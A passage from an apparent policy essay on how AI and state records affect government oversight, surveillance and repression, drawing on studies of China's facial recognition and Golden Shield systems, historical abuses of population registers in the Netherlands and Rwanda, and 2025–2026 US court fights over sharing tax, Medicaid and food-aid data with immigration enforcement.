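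Which remedy would work depends partly on whether the ratchet requires acceleration. If the main problem is that legislatures act too late, they need to act faster or make agencies wait for permission. If the main problem is that agencies keep data they should not have collected, even a slow legislature could do a lot by requiring them to delete it.

### Making the state readable

AI could also help citizens and courts see what the state is doing. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this scrutability and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. An agency's decision is scrutable if outsiders can understand the reasons for it and identify who is responsible.

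Caputo argues that the US government has been getting harder to scrutinize since it created expert agencies to regulate the railways in the 1880s. Judges could not check an agency's economics or chemistry, so they checked its procedures. Agencies responded by documenting everything, which made their decisions even harder to understand. A recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

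Software that can read such a record reduces the work of oversight. A judge's staff could ask it which assumptions a rule depends on. An agency could group 700,000 comments by the objections they raise and answer each group. Someone refused a disability benefit could learn which evidence was missing, where today she might get a form letter.

Caputo thinks AI can help most with these high-volume decisions, in which officials apply fairly definite rules to individual cases. It can make expert reasoning in technical rule-making easier to inspect, but it can't remove scientific uncertainty. In choices between values, such as privacy and security, AI should only set out the options, because a model that appears to settle the matter would hide a political decision.

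He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI themselves. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions. If an update to a system in effect changed the rule, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, rather than to those that simply claimed expertise.

No government has yet tried this design, and its parts depend on each other. A fluent explanation of a refusal can be wrong about why the system refused, so the audit would have to test the decisions themselves. Caputo acknowledges this risk and says human officials share it. Outsiders also need access to the records. A police intelligence unit that discloses nothing still gains from AI that reads citizens' files, but citizens can't use their own AI to check the unit's records. AI therefore makes existing disclosure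 rules more valuable by making records easier to read, but it doesn't create those rules.

### Quiet records

A more digital government might become harder to inspect. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) is named after ministers in imperial China who controlled which documents reached the emperor. They determined what he knew, even though he kept the right to decide. Niu argues that AI systems that select, summarise and draft documents could gain similar influence, and could keep the public from hearing about failures.

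To look for signs of this, Niu compared ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024 using two measures. The United Nations' Online Service Index rates how far governments have moved their services online. The AI Incident Database draws on media reports and other public sources, and Niu recorded whether it listed any incident in a country that year. Niu followed changes within each country, used the previous year's index score and allowed for a steady trend over time.

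A rise of 0.1 in a country's index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident the next year. The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only six countries, too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable. The number of incidents per person showed no clear relationship with the index.

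The correlation can't show that governments hid anything. An administration that prevents failures and one that conceals them both leave a clean public record, as Niu acknowledges. The database also covers incidents of every kind, including those at private companies. It isn't obvious how better online government services, such as passport renewal, would keep news of a company's faulty chatbot from being published. A steady trend also would not account for a sudden change in how much journalists wrote about AI.

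Niu points to the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals, in which harm built up for years in highly digital administrations. These cases show that an administration can fail badly while its record shows few signs of trouble, but not how often this happens. Complaints, journalists and official inquiries eventually exposed these failures, so we can't use them to learn about failures that stayed hidden.

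The study does show that a low count of public incidents is poor evidence of safety. A better test would be to draw a random sample of an agency's automated decisions and have independent reviewers decide the same cases again. The low count would be reassuring if they found few errors, but many errors would mean that people had been unable to complain or that nobody had listened.

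## The view that states with AI will still see badly

An agency that keeps its failures out of the record misleads its own leaders as well as the public. Sceptics about AI think this is normal in government, and that a state with far more data may not know much more. They argue that a lot of useful knowledge is never recorded, that frightened people falsify the records that do exist, and that a system for identifying suspects has to make more of one kind of mistake to make fewer of another.

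### Knowledge that stays out of the file

Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge people gain by doing something for years in one place. In one of his examples, Squanto, a Native American, advised English settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The leaves respond to that year's spring in that valley, so they are a better guide than a fixed date. An official who wanted one planting date for a whole province would lose this information.

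Scott also described people changing the thing officials measured. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside and which roughly indicated the size of the house. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. The count became a worse guide to size, and families lived with less light and air.

AI could make some metis easier to record, for example by comparing photographs of oak trees with later harvests. But a nurse who knows which families will open the door to her, and at what time of day, may never write it down. Losing this knowledge hurts the state's ability to provide services more than its ability to repress, because the nurse needs the family's cooperation, while a police officer with an address can enter by force.

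### What frightened people leave out

An authoritarian ruler wants to know how many people are discontented and to stop them from finding one another. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) explains why these aims conflict. People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so a government that looks secure can fall when a small protest reveals how many others share the protesters' anger. Some regimes therefore run opinion polls whose results only officials may see.

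The political scientist Eddie Yang calls the effect of this silence on AI the "authoritarian data problem". Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that the more a state represses its citizens, the less a model can learn from what they say. According to Farrell, Yang tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a Chinese social media company's model for scoring the political sensitivity of posts. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there used the political language that Weibo users avoided.

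Censors therefore benefit from free speech in other countries, but perhaps not enough to catch coded speech at home. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that Weibo users invent puns and euphemisms that rarely appear on Western sites. Chinese platforms still use human reviewers for ambiguous posts. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't supply censors with examples of coded speech.

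Propaganda can also distort what models learn. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that censored and uniform text from authoritarian states can influence AI built in democracies. Fortune (2026) reports an audit of several older GPT and Claude models that used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions when researchers asked in the local language instead of English. A ruler who used such a model to find out how people saw his government might get answers shaped by his own propaganda.

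### What officials leave out

Officials have their own reasons to mislead a ruler. *Juking the Stats* explains that central leaders often use economic statistics to judge local officials because proper audits cost too much. A governor whose promotion depends on growth therefore has a reason to overstate it.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) apply this to AI in *Spirals of Delusion*, arguing that a model trained on false reports will repeat them, and that its errors will last longer in a country where few people can criticise it openly. Farrell later called the article's arguments "plausibility claims" and treated Yang's test as the real evidence. But Yang studied what citizens wrote, not what officials reported, so the test supports only half of the argument.

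### Where to set the threshold

A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which someone acts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. If it is high, they miss real opponents. Because opponents are rare, most alarms are false, as with the street cameras.

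Anastasopoulos and Lian expect China to swing between tight and loose settings, partly because the people who run the system want different things. The central government wants stability without a backlash. It judges local officials on preventing protests, which gives them reasons to crack down early and manipulate the figures. The firms that sell the technology have reasons to overstate its reliability. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the national internet regulator, which lets the central government see the settings but doesn't remove these conflicts.

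Their main example is China's health code, a green, yellow or red status that determined where people could go during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Protests against the restrictions spread in November 2022, and the government abruptly loosened the rules in December. It was also responding to other pressures, including the state of the economy. The case is better evidence that errors cause anger than that AI makes policy unstable.

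A 2022 episode in Henan province also counts against the sceptics. Officials there reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The codes gave the government no accurate information about the depositors' health, but they still worked as a means of repression. Local control over the system made this abuse possible.

Divided control doesn't reliably protect people in democracies either. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six policing, surveillance and military systems from countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Russia and China. They found that centralised systems often escaped formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that nobody had to answer for the harm. They chose systems that already raised such concerns, so the comparison can't show how often fragmentation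 prevents abuse.

Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no improvement in AI can remove the dilemma. Their claim holds for any system that makes mistakes, but a more accurate model raises fewer false alarms, so the police can set a lower threshold.

### Traces that nobody meant as reports

AI can also use evidence other than what people choose to tell the government. A governor can inflate a harvest figure in a report, but he can't easily change a satellite picture of the fields. A worker who praises the government in a survey may carry a phone that records her presence at a banned meeting.

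Language models can also read the free text that earlier software handled badly. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of unknown origin that appears to contain instructions for training a model to censor. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, expects such a model to work faster and make finer distinctions than keyword filters and human reviewers. Language models also learn from text written in many countries, so they may already have some of the benefit that Yang's model got from Twitter.

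This reply most weakens the argument about officials, since a ruler can check their reports against other evidence. But somebody still has to confirm that the satellite estimates match real harvests. Officials will also learn which traces the capital uses. If it judges towns by their brightness at night, a mayor can leave the street lamps on. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

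The argument about citizens is stronger. Phone data may show that a woman went to work during a demonstration, but she would do that whether she supported the government or was waiting for more people to join the protest. Her movements show what she does under present conditions, while the ruler wants to know what she would do if the government looked weak. In 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which a censor could not have anticipated from an archive of banned phrases.

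A state may therefore be able to identify nearly everyone at a protest without knowing how many people at home wish they were there. Evidence on protests can show how much identifying people helps a ruler on its own.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures, the level of government between provinces and counties. They identified 9,267 protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 in a database of news reports. They searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition firms. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

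Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with about 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest.

Their method relies on the fact that a storm can affect whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy facial recognition. It works as follows:

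1. They identified days when unrest occurred somewhere else in China, since local weather matters little if nobody anywhere is mobilising.
2. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, that best predicted local unrest. This gave the researchers less room to pick whichever measures suited their argument.
3. They then estimated how much the police bought after the unrest that the weather predicted. The effect was larger than in the simple comparison, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

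Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. So Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly the same kind of weather led to unrest in places that already had a lot of facial recognition and places that had little. Having one standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A larger combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras at least halved the effect, while cameras alone made no clear difference. The technology had no such effect when the buyers were hospitals, schools or other offices outside public security, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how modern the local government was.

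This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Although no one controlled the weather, places that bought more of the technology may have differed in other ways that reduced unrest. And if better surveillance helped officials keep protests out of the news, the database would show less unrest even if the number of protests hadn't changed. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has not generally censored reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results when they analysed protests, demands and threats separately.

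The contracts also helped the firms that won them. Two years after a firm's first contract with police in an area of high unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think police data and revenue both helped. They found no sign that other firms lost out. Government spending on repression can therefore fund better tools, which later buyers get without paying the full cost of development.

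Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their findings are compatible with much of the sceptical case, because the police needed to recognise people who had protested before or were gathering now, not to know what the population believed. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does this well. They mainly doubt whether it can find future opponents among millions of people whom nobody yet suspects.

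### Arrests in place of handouts

If surveillance makes opponents easier to find, a ruler may also spend less on keeping everyone else content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, divides a ruler's critics into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who can't tell them apart can offer welfare to everyone, which won't win over the radicals but may keep the moderates from joining protests. Once the police can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing welfare to everyone.

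Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a person on the police watch list bought a ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This stage used very little AI. The second stage added street cameras, and later facial recognition.

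Because some places completed each stage before others, Xu could compare how their budgets and arrests changed. About 40 prefectures had finished the first stage by 2005. Counties in those prefectures then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, courts and prosecutors than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. For the second stage, Xu used a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners and found that counties in the camera pilot detained about 0.1 more a year, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties.

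The evidence on handouts is more mixed:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|
| Security spending, first stage | 28.8 million yuan more per county |
| Welfare spending, first stage | 30.7 million yuan less per county |
| Agricultural spending, first stage | 9.9 million yuan less per county |
| Education spending, first stage | No clear change |
| Hospital beds, second stage | 2.4 percent fewer |
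| Grain production, second stage | 4.7 percent less |
| Welfare centres and school enrolment, second stage | No clear change |

The lower figures mean slower growth than in other counties, not necessarily a cut. Grain production is also a doubtful measure of handouts. Xu includes it because counties pay to support farming, and argues that city cameras could hardly affect crops in any other way. But a county that is turning into a city might install cameras while losing farmland. The welfare spending figures are more convincing, and the shortfall is larger than a transfer to the security budget would explain.

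The Chinese evidence supports Xu's claim about arrests better than the claim about welfare, and it doesn't show that surveillance lowered the overall cost of repression. Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, but Xu found higher security spending, even though the central government paid for most of the surveillance system. A government that can catch more opponents may choose to pursue more. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget, and thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total.

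Both studies concern systems that police bought before language models were widely used, so they are a better guide to identifying people than to reading what people write. More recent work suggests that fear of surveillance may fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that they then get used to it and revise their view of the risk. Xu also found that by 2017 the camera counties no longer detained more political prisoners than the others. The police might have already caught most activists, which a ruler would much prefer, or activists might have learned to hide. Xu's data can't distinguish these explanations.

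### Why repression can tolerate more errors

A state can repress effectively with information too inaccurate to run a welfare programme. Suppose police flag 1,000 people as likely organisers of a protest, and only 10 of them are. If the police detain all 1,000, 990 of the detainees are not organisers, but the protest still loses the 10 who are. A pension office that sent 990 of its 1,000 payments to people who weren't entitled to them would waste almost its whole budget.

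The difference depends on what a mistake costs the person in charge. Let *p* be the share of flagged people who really are organisers, *V* the ruler's gain from detaining an organiser, and *C* the ruler's cost from detaining anyone else. Detaining everyone on the list benefits the ruler if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the example *p* is 1 percent, so the ruler gains as long as *C*, the harm to him from a wrongful detention, is less than 1/99 of his gain from a correct one. He can also reduce *C* by closing courts and newspapers, which prevents victims from getting compensation or attention. Blocking a train ticket provokes less anger than an arrest, and many people may never learn why it happened. The pension office can't reduce its losses this way, because each wrong payment costs it as much as a right one.

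Missing someone also matters less to the police than to a pension office. Police may stop a protest by detaining enough organisers to keep the rest from coordinating, but a pension office fails each widow it misses, even if it pays all the others.

This asymmetry has exceptions on both sides. A ruler who fears a coup needs to know which general is plotting, because arresting loyal officers could create the conspiracy he wanted to prevent. Some services can tolerate many errors, such as vaccination reminders sent to families whose children have already had the dose. But the asymmetry holds for many tasks that cheap AI makes possible, such as drawing up long lists of suspects and deciding who gets a payment.

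### When the mistakes reach too many people

Wrongful arrests can still hurt a ruler. Xu reviews earlier research and finds that large-scale, indiscriminate repression can bring international sanctions, damage the economy, provoke mass protest and divide the elite. Targeted repression also deters people better, because someone who expects to be arrested either way has less reason to obey.

However, the share of arrests that are wrongful is a poor measure of this danger. In the city above, 99 percent of detentions were wrongful, but a person who stayed quiet had only about a 0.1 percent chance of being detained, so most people could still feel that obedience kept them safe. If the police instead detained 100,000 people to catch the same ten organisers, the wrongful share would rise only from 99 to 99.99 percent, but the risk to a quiet person would rise to about 10 percent. Many more families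 would know an innocent prisoner, and the threat of detention would deter people much less.

The health codes came much closer to the second case. They restricted people with no interest in politics, and obeying the rules didn't protect them from a wrong code. The Golden Shield's watch list was closer to the first, since most travellers could buy a ticket without trouble.

A ruler can also suffer less from mistakes by concentrating them on an unpopular minority. Its members may then face a high risk whatever they do, while everyone else remains fairly safe. Sania and colleagues found that some of the systems they studied recorded protected traits that could identify members of vulnerable groups. For such a group, an inaccurate system may be more dangerous than an accurate one, because the police can treat membership as a sign of guilt.

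Poor information doesn't necessarily make a government give up, either. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, and that the crackdown may have killed more than 30,000. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias against crowds, which it could do without knowing who was in them.

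## Whether records made for services are turned against the people in them

Rounding up a minority whose members live scattered among their neighbours is harder than firing on a crowd, because the government has to know who they are. A list that another office has already made can save it years of work. Using records for a purpose other than the one officials collected them for is called repurposing, and some of the worst crimes of the twentieth century involved it. It is much less clear how often repurposing happens, or how much a good register adds to the harm that a persecuting government would have done anyway.

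### Ten documented cases

In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) reviewed ten cases linking population data to forced migration, internment or genocide. Six are from the Holocaust. The others are the removal of Native Americans from their lands, Stalin's deportation of minorities, the American internment of people of Japanese ancestry and the Rwandan genocide. The list includes attempts as well as completed abuses. In occupied Norway, for example, the head of the statistics agency proposed a major new data collection that would have further endangered people already at risk.

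Macrodata, the totals for large areas, help a government plan a policy or make propaganda for it. By 1937 Stalin's government was apparently using the census mainly for such totals, to judge the results of policies that included forced migration, and getting names from other files.

Troops can use mesodata, which are totals for small areas, to decide where to go. A single total may be enough for a small village, but in a large city they need figures for each block, like those on the census maps that the US military received before it interned Japanese Americans. Police can use microdata, which are records of individuals, to look for named people, as they did in the Netherlands.

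Seltzer and Anderson add a fourth resource, the expertise of the people who manage the data. In the twentieth-century cases they studied, professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism seemed to explain officials' cooperation better than ideology, patriotism or fear. Several of these officials were among the most respected in their field. A competent, apolitical statistics office therefore protects people less than it might seem to, because its staff may see a persecution as a chance to build the system they always wanted.

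### The Dutch register

The Netherlands finished building a comprehensive population register shortly before the Second World War. Each resident had a personal card, which the municipality updated and sent on when the person moved. The card recorded religion along with more routine facts. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics bureau, wrote that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and help social research.

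Germany invaded in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst as head of the population registration office, had adapted the system to create registers of Jews and Gypsies. The occupation authorities ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Lentz's office also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and officials stamped a J on the cards of Jews. Police used the registers and cards to catch people for deportation to the death camps.

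According to Seltzer and Anderson, 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, the highest rate in any occupied country in western Europe, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. In September 1941 the German commissioner for administration and justice in the Netherlands stressed how important the registration system was.

But the three countries differed in much more than their records:

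| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jewish death rate** | 73 percent | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| **Government under occupation** | German civilian administration | German military administration until mid-1944 | French government, with a German military administration in the north |
| **Population register before the war** | Municipal cards to a national design | Municipal registers | None |
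| **Possible ways out** | Through occupied Belgium and France, or by sea | Through occupied France | To Spain, Switzerland or, until late 1942, the unoccupied south |

Nazi party officials and the SS had more influence over the civilian administration in the Netherlands than over the generals in Belgium. France's own government helped to deport foreign Jews but was more reluctant to hand over French citizens. Belgium had kept municipal population registers since the nineteenth century, which makes it hard to blame the register alone. The Germans also ordered Jews to register in Belgium and northern France in the autumn of 1940, so all three countries had lists. The Dutch lists were probably more complete, since officials could check them against the general register.

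Later research by Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes followed what happened to Jews in each Dutch municipality and found that the chance of survival varied widely. Croes linked some of the variation to how hard the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding. Robert Braun found that Jews more often escaped deportation if they lived near a congregation that was a local minority, such as a Catholic one in a Protestant area.

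All these towns had the same kind of register and the same national occupation government, so neither can explain why survival differed between them. But the register may still have raised the danger equally in every town, and comparing towns would not reveal that effect.

To isolate the register's effect, a researcher needs to compare registered and unregistered people in the same country. Seltzer and Anderson offer a comparison of this kind. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although one would expect foreigners with less money and fewer local friends to do worse. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration.

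The comparison is suggestive, but refugees differed from Dutch Jews in other ways too. They had already lived under the Nazis and had more reason to distrust official forms. German refugees also held many administrative posts in the transit camp at Westerbork, and holding one could delay deportation. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare registered and unregistered refugees.

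The occupiers classed about 140,000 people in the Netherlands as full Jews. If they had died at the same rate as Jews in Belgium, about 46,000 fewer would have died. The register probably accounts for only part of that difference, because the form of occupation and the lack of escape routes also made the Netherlands more dangerous, but even a tenth of it would be 4,600 deaths.

Shortly after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the register and the census. They kept the register, which suggests that they saw the main danger in recording people's religion rather than where everyone lived.

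### Counting people in order to move them

In the nineteenth century, US officials carried out many censuses of Native American nations, some of them under treaties signed between 1817 and 1868. Officials used the figures to divide land and annual payments fairly and to allocate seats on tribal councils, but also to plan removals to the west.

Other censuses had a single purpose. After Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, War Department agents counted the Choctaw that year, the Creek in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835 in connection with their expulsion from land east of the Mississippi. These counts belong in a history of how states use population data to do harm, but they aren't examples of repurposing. Officials collected the data for removal, so a rule against using it for a new purpose would not have protected anyone.

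At the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, officials issued numbered brass tags after an 1884 census. A tag's shape showed the wearer's tribe, a letter showed his band and a number identified him. A former officer recalled how a colleague caught some deer poachers by walking along a line of men and looking only at their tags. He didn't need to know anyone's name or face because the tag linked each man to an entry in a book, a link that facial recognition makes without a tag.

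### Identity cards in Rwanda

Rwanda's register shows how long a category can outlast the policy that created it. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used population registration to sort people into Hutu and Tutsi, categories that had been less definite before. It did so mainly to favour Tutsis, on pseudoscientific racial grounds. In 1959 the Belgians switched their support to the Hutus, but they kept the register and its identity cards, and the governments that followed independence in 1962 kept them too.

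The system was still running when the genocide of Tutsis began in April 1994. Each commune's office sent the prefecture and the capital monthly population figures by ethnicity, lists of births, deaths, marriages and moves, and a yearly list of residents. Seltzer and Anderson report that the organisers used this information to plan and help carry out the killings, although as of 2001 historians had not worked out its role in detail.

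The cards mattered most among strangers. A militiaman at a roadblock could decide whether to kill a traveller by reading the ethnic entry on their card. In villages, neighbours usually knew who was Tutsi and could guide the killers without any records. Deleting the entry would therefore have helped some people escape, especially those on the move, but it would not have hidden most Tutsis from their neighbours.

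Tutsis in the 1930s had little reason to object to being registered under a category that brought them better treatment, and they could not have known who would control the register sixty years later.

### What a list of abuses leaves out

Seltzer and Anderson chose their cases because an abuse had occurred or somebody had prepared for one, and they warn that the cases are not necessarily representative. The cases can help explain how records are abused, but not how often. To estimate the risk, a researcher would also have to count the registers that nobody abused and the years in which no abuse occurred.

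The estimated risk that a register will be abused depends heavily on how many past abuses historians have missed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 countries each keep a detailed register for 50 years, and historians know of ten major abuses in that time. The risk for each register is then 0.2 percent a year, or about a 10 percent chance of at least one major abuse in 50 years. If historians had missed another 30 abuses, that chance would be about 33 percent.

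Historians may have missed some cases. Seltzer and Anderson describe widespread silence among statistical agencies, partly from ignorance and partly from fear that people would stop answering the census. They list places that deserve investigation, including colonial Africa, apartheid South Africa and the communist states of eastern Europe, but they expect inquiries to clear the record-keepers in many of the weaker cases. Their ten cases also leave out other kinds of records. In Sri Lanka in 1983, rioters apparently used lists drawn from voting and tax records to find Tamil homes and businesses.

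Some registers created under colonial rule were later put to beneficial use. Japan set up population registration in its colonies Taiwan and Korea. The registers outlasted Japanese rule, and researchers later used them to help measure whether family planning programmes worked. A search for human rights abuses would miss this use, but it doesn't prove that the same registers were never used for repression.

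### The Nordic registers

People who think registers are safe under trustworthy governments often point to the Nordic countries. A 1686 law required Swedish parish priests to register their parishioners, and Sweden gave every resident a personal identity number in 1947. Denmark has had municipal population registers since 1924 and a central one since 1968. Nordic governments use their registers to run elections, pay pensions and invite people to cancer screening, and no elected Nordic government has used one to organise anything like the Dutch deportations.

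Like the Netherlands, Denmark had local registers when Germany occupied it. In October 1943 most Danish Jews escaped to Sweden by boat after a warning that the Germans were about to arrest them. More than nine in ten of Denmark's Jews survived. They had a neutral country a few miles away and many people willing to help, which apparently mattered far more than whether officials knew their addresses.

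Nordic countries have also had abuses, however. Norway is among Seltzer and Anderson's six Holocaust cases, and Norwegian police under the occupation registered Jews and helped to deport more than a third of them. In 2013 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a file on more than 4,000 people, most of them Roma and many of them children. Although this was a police file rather than the national register, it shows that an ethnic minority can be listed even in a country with good public services and strong courts.

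Denmark is a milder, legal example. Since 2018 it has used register data to identify housing estates where, among other criteria, more than half of the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Some of these estates must then reduce their share of family public housing, and residents can lose their homes. The government says it wants to prevent segregation. For the families who have to move, the register is one reason for their eviction, although officials needed only totals for each estate.

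Elected governments have not used Nordic registers for mass persecution, but minorities have suffered less severe harm through them. The absence of mass persecution is less reassuring than it seems, because the Netherlands was also a stable democracy when it built its register in the 1930s, and an observer in 1938 could have cited it as a safe case. The danger came from a change in who controlled the files. How well a country runs its register today doesn't show how likely such a change is.

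### Tax records in the United States

The United States is now a test of whether a government with elections and independent courts will repurpose service records on a large scale. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", meaning records that one agency holds and others can't easily use. The order presented wider sharing as a way to find waste and fraud, and it covered data from state programmes that receive federal money. StateScoop describes the order as bypassing established privacy protections. But an executive order can't repeal a law, and courts have since had to decide which transfers the law allows.

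Tax records have the strongest legal protection of those in dispute. After President Richard Nixon's administration abused taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. An agency that wants someone's address for an investigation must supply the person's name and an address, so it can only ask about people it has already identified.

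In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, could check names and addresses against tax records. The acting head of the IRS resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). That summer ICE asked for the latest addresses of up to 1.28 million people.

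The IRS's procedure accepted ICE's requests for taxpayer records if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, even one that wasn't a real postal code. The IRS had given ICE 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped the sharing in November 2025, as Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

The judge later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, equivalent to nine-tenths of the records it shared. The IRS admitted to an error of less than 5 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. That figure covered cases where ICE had sent an incomplete address and the IRS mistakenly supplied more information. The judge's figure is much higher because she objected to the procedure itself.

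The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled on the sharing twice. In February 2026, in a separate case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the IRS must give out addresses of this kind when it receives a valid request. On 8 September, a different panel upheld the block on the IRS procedure because the IRS had not checked that the requests were valid. ICE can therefore obtain some taxpayers' addresses, but a request covering a million names isn't valid just because each entry has a number in the required field.

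### Health, food and shelter records

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, needs its members' addresses and immigration status to decide who qualifies. In 2025, ICE dropped its policy against using healthcare data for immigration enforcement. States sued in July, and in August a federal court in California blocked the sharing of their Medicaid data.

In December the judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed some of the data sharing to resume. He ruled that the law clearly authorised sharing basic biographical, location and contact details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*. In the states that had sued, the ruling allowed sharing these details only for immigrants without lawful status.

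On 7 January 2026, the day after the new order took effect, Medicaid officials sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE then passed the data to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir operates an app called ELITE, which shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Judge Chhabria paused the sharing in late May.

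ICE was supposed to delete the data, but Medicaid officials accidentally sent it the same dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it had deleted that copy and had not used it for enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January file. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure the agency had found every version, though Palantir says its copy is gone.

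This illustrates Alston and Carugati's point that a court can stop a future transfer of records far more easily than it can recover records already transferred. It also shows that officials can expose millions of people by mistake as well as by policy.

On 3 September, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out how to protect others who are lawfully in the country temporarily, such as people with Temporary Protected Status.

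The government has had less success with food aid records, at least in the states that resisted. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded the names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of people who receive SNAP benefits (formerly food stamps). About 42 million Americans use the programme each month. At least 27 states handed over data, according to NPR's *At least 27 states turned over sensitive data about food stamp recipients*.

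Other states sued, and in October a judge stopped the department from punishing them for refusing. She thought the demand was probably unlawful, partly because officials had said they would use the data for purposes unrelated to overseeing benefits, according to the Illinois Attorney General. In February 2026, after the department again threatened to withhold money, she partly granted the states' request for further protection, though her orders cover only people in the states that sued. The case was still going on in April, when the states amended their complaint, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *SNAP Data Demand*.

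Local records are now in dispute too. Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge ordered New York City to comply with a subpoena for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter. That subpoena is much narrower than a demand for every Medicaid member's address. But a shelter can hardly operate without knowing who sleeps there, so its residents can't avoid the risk without giving up their beds.

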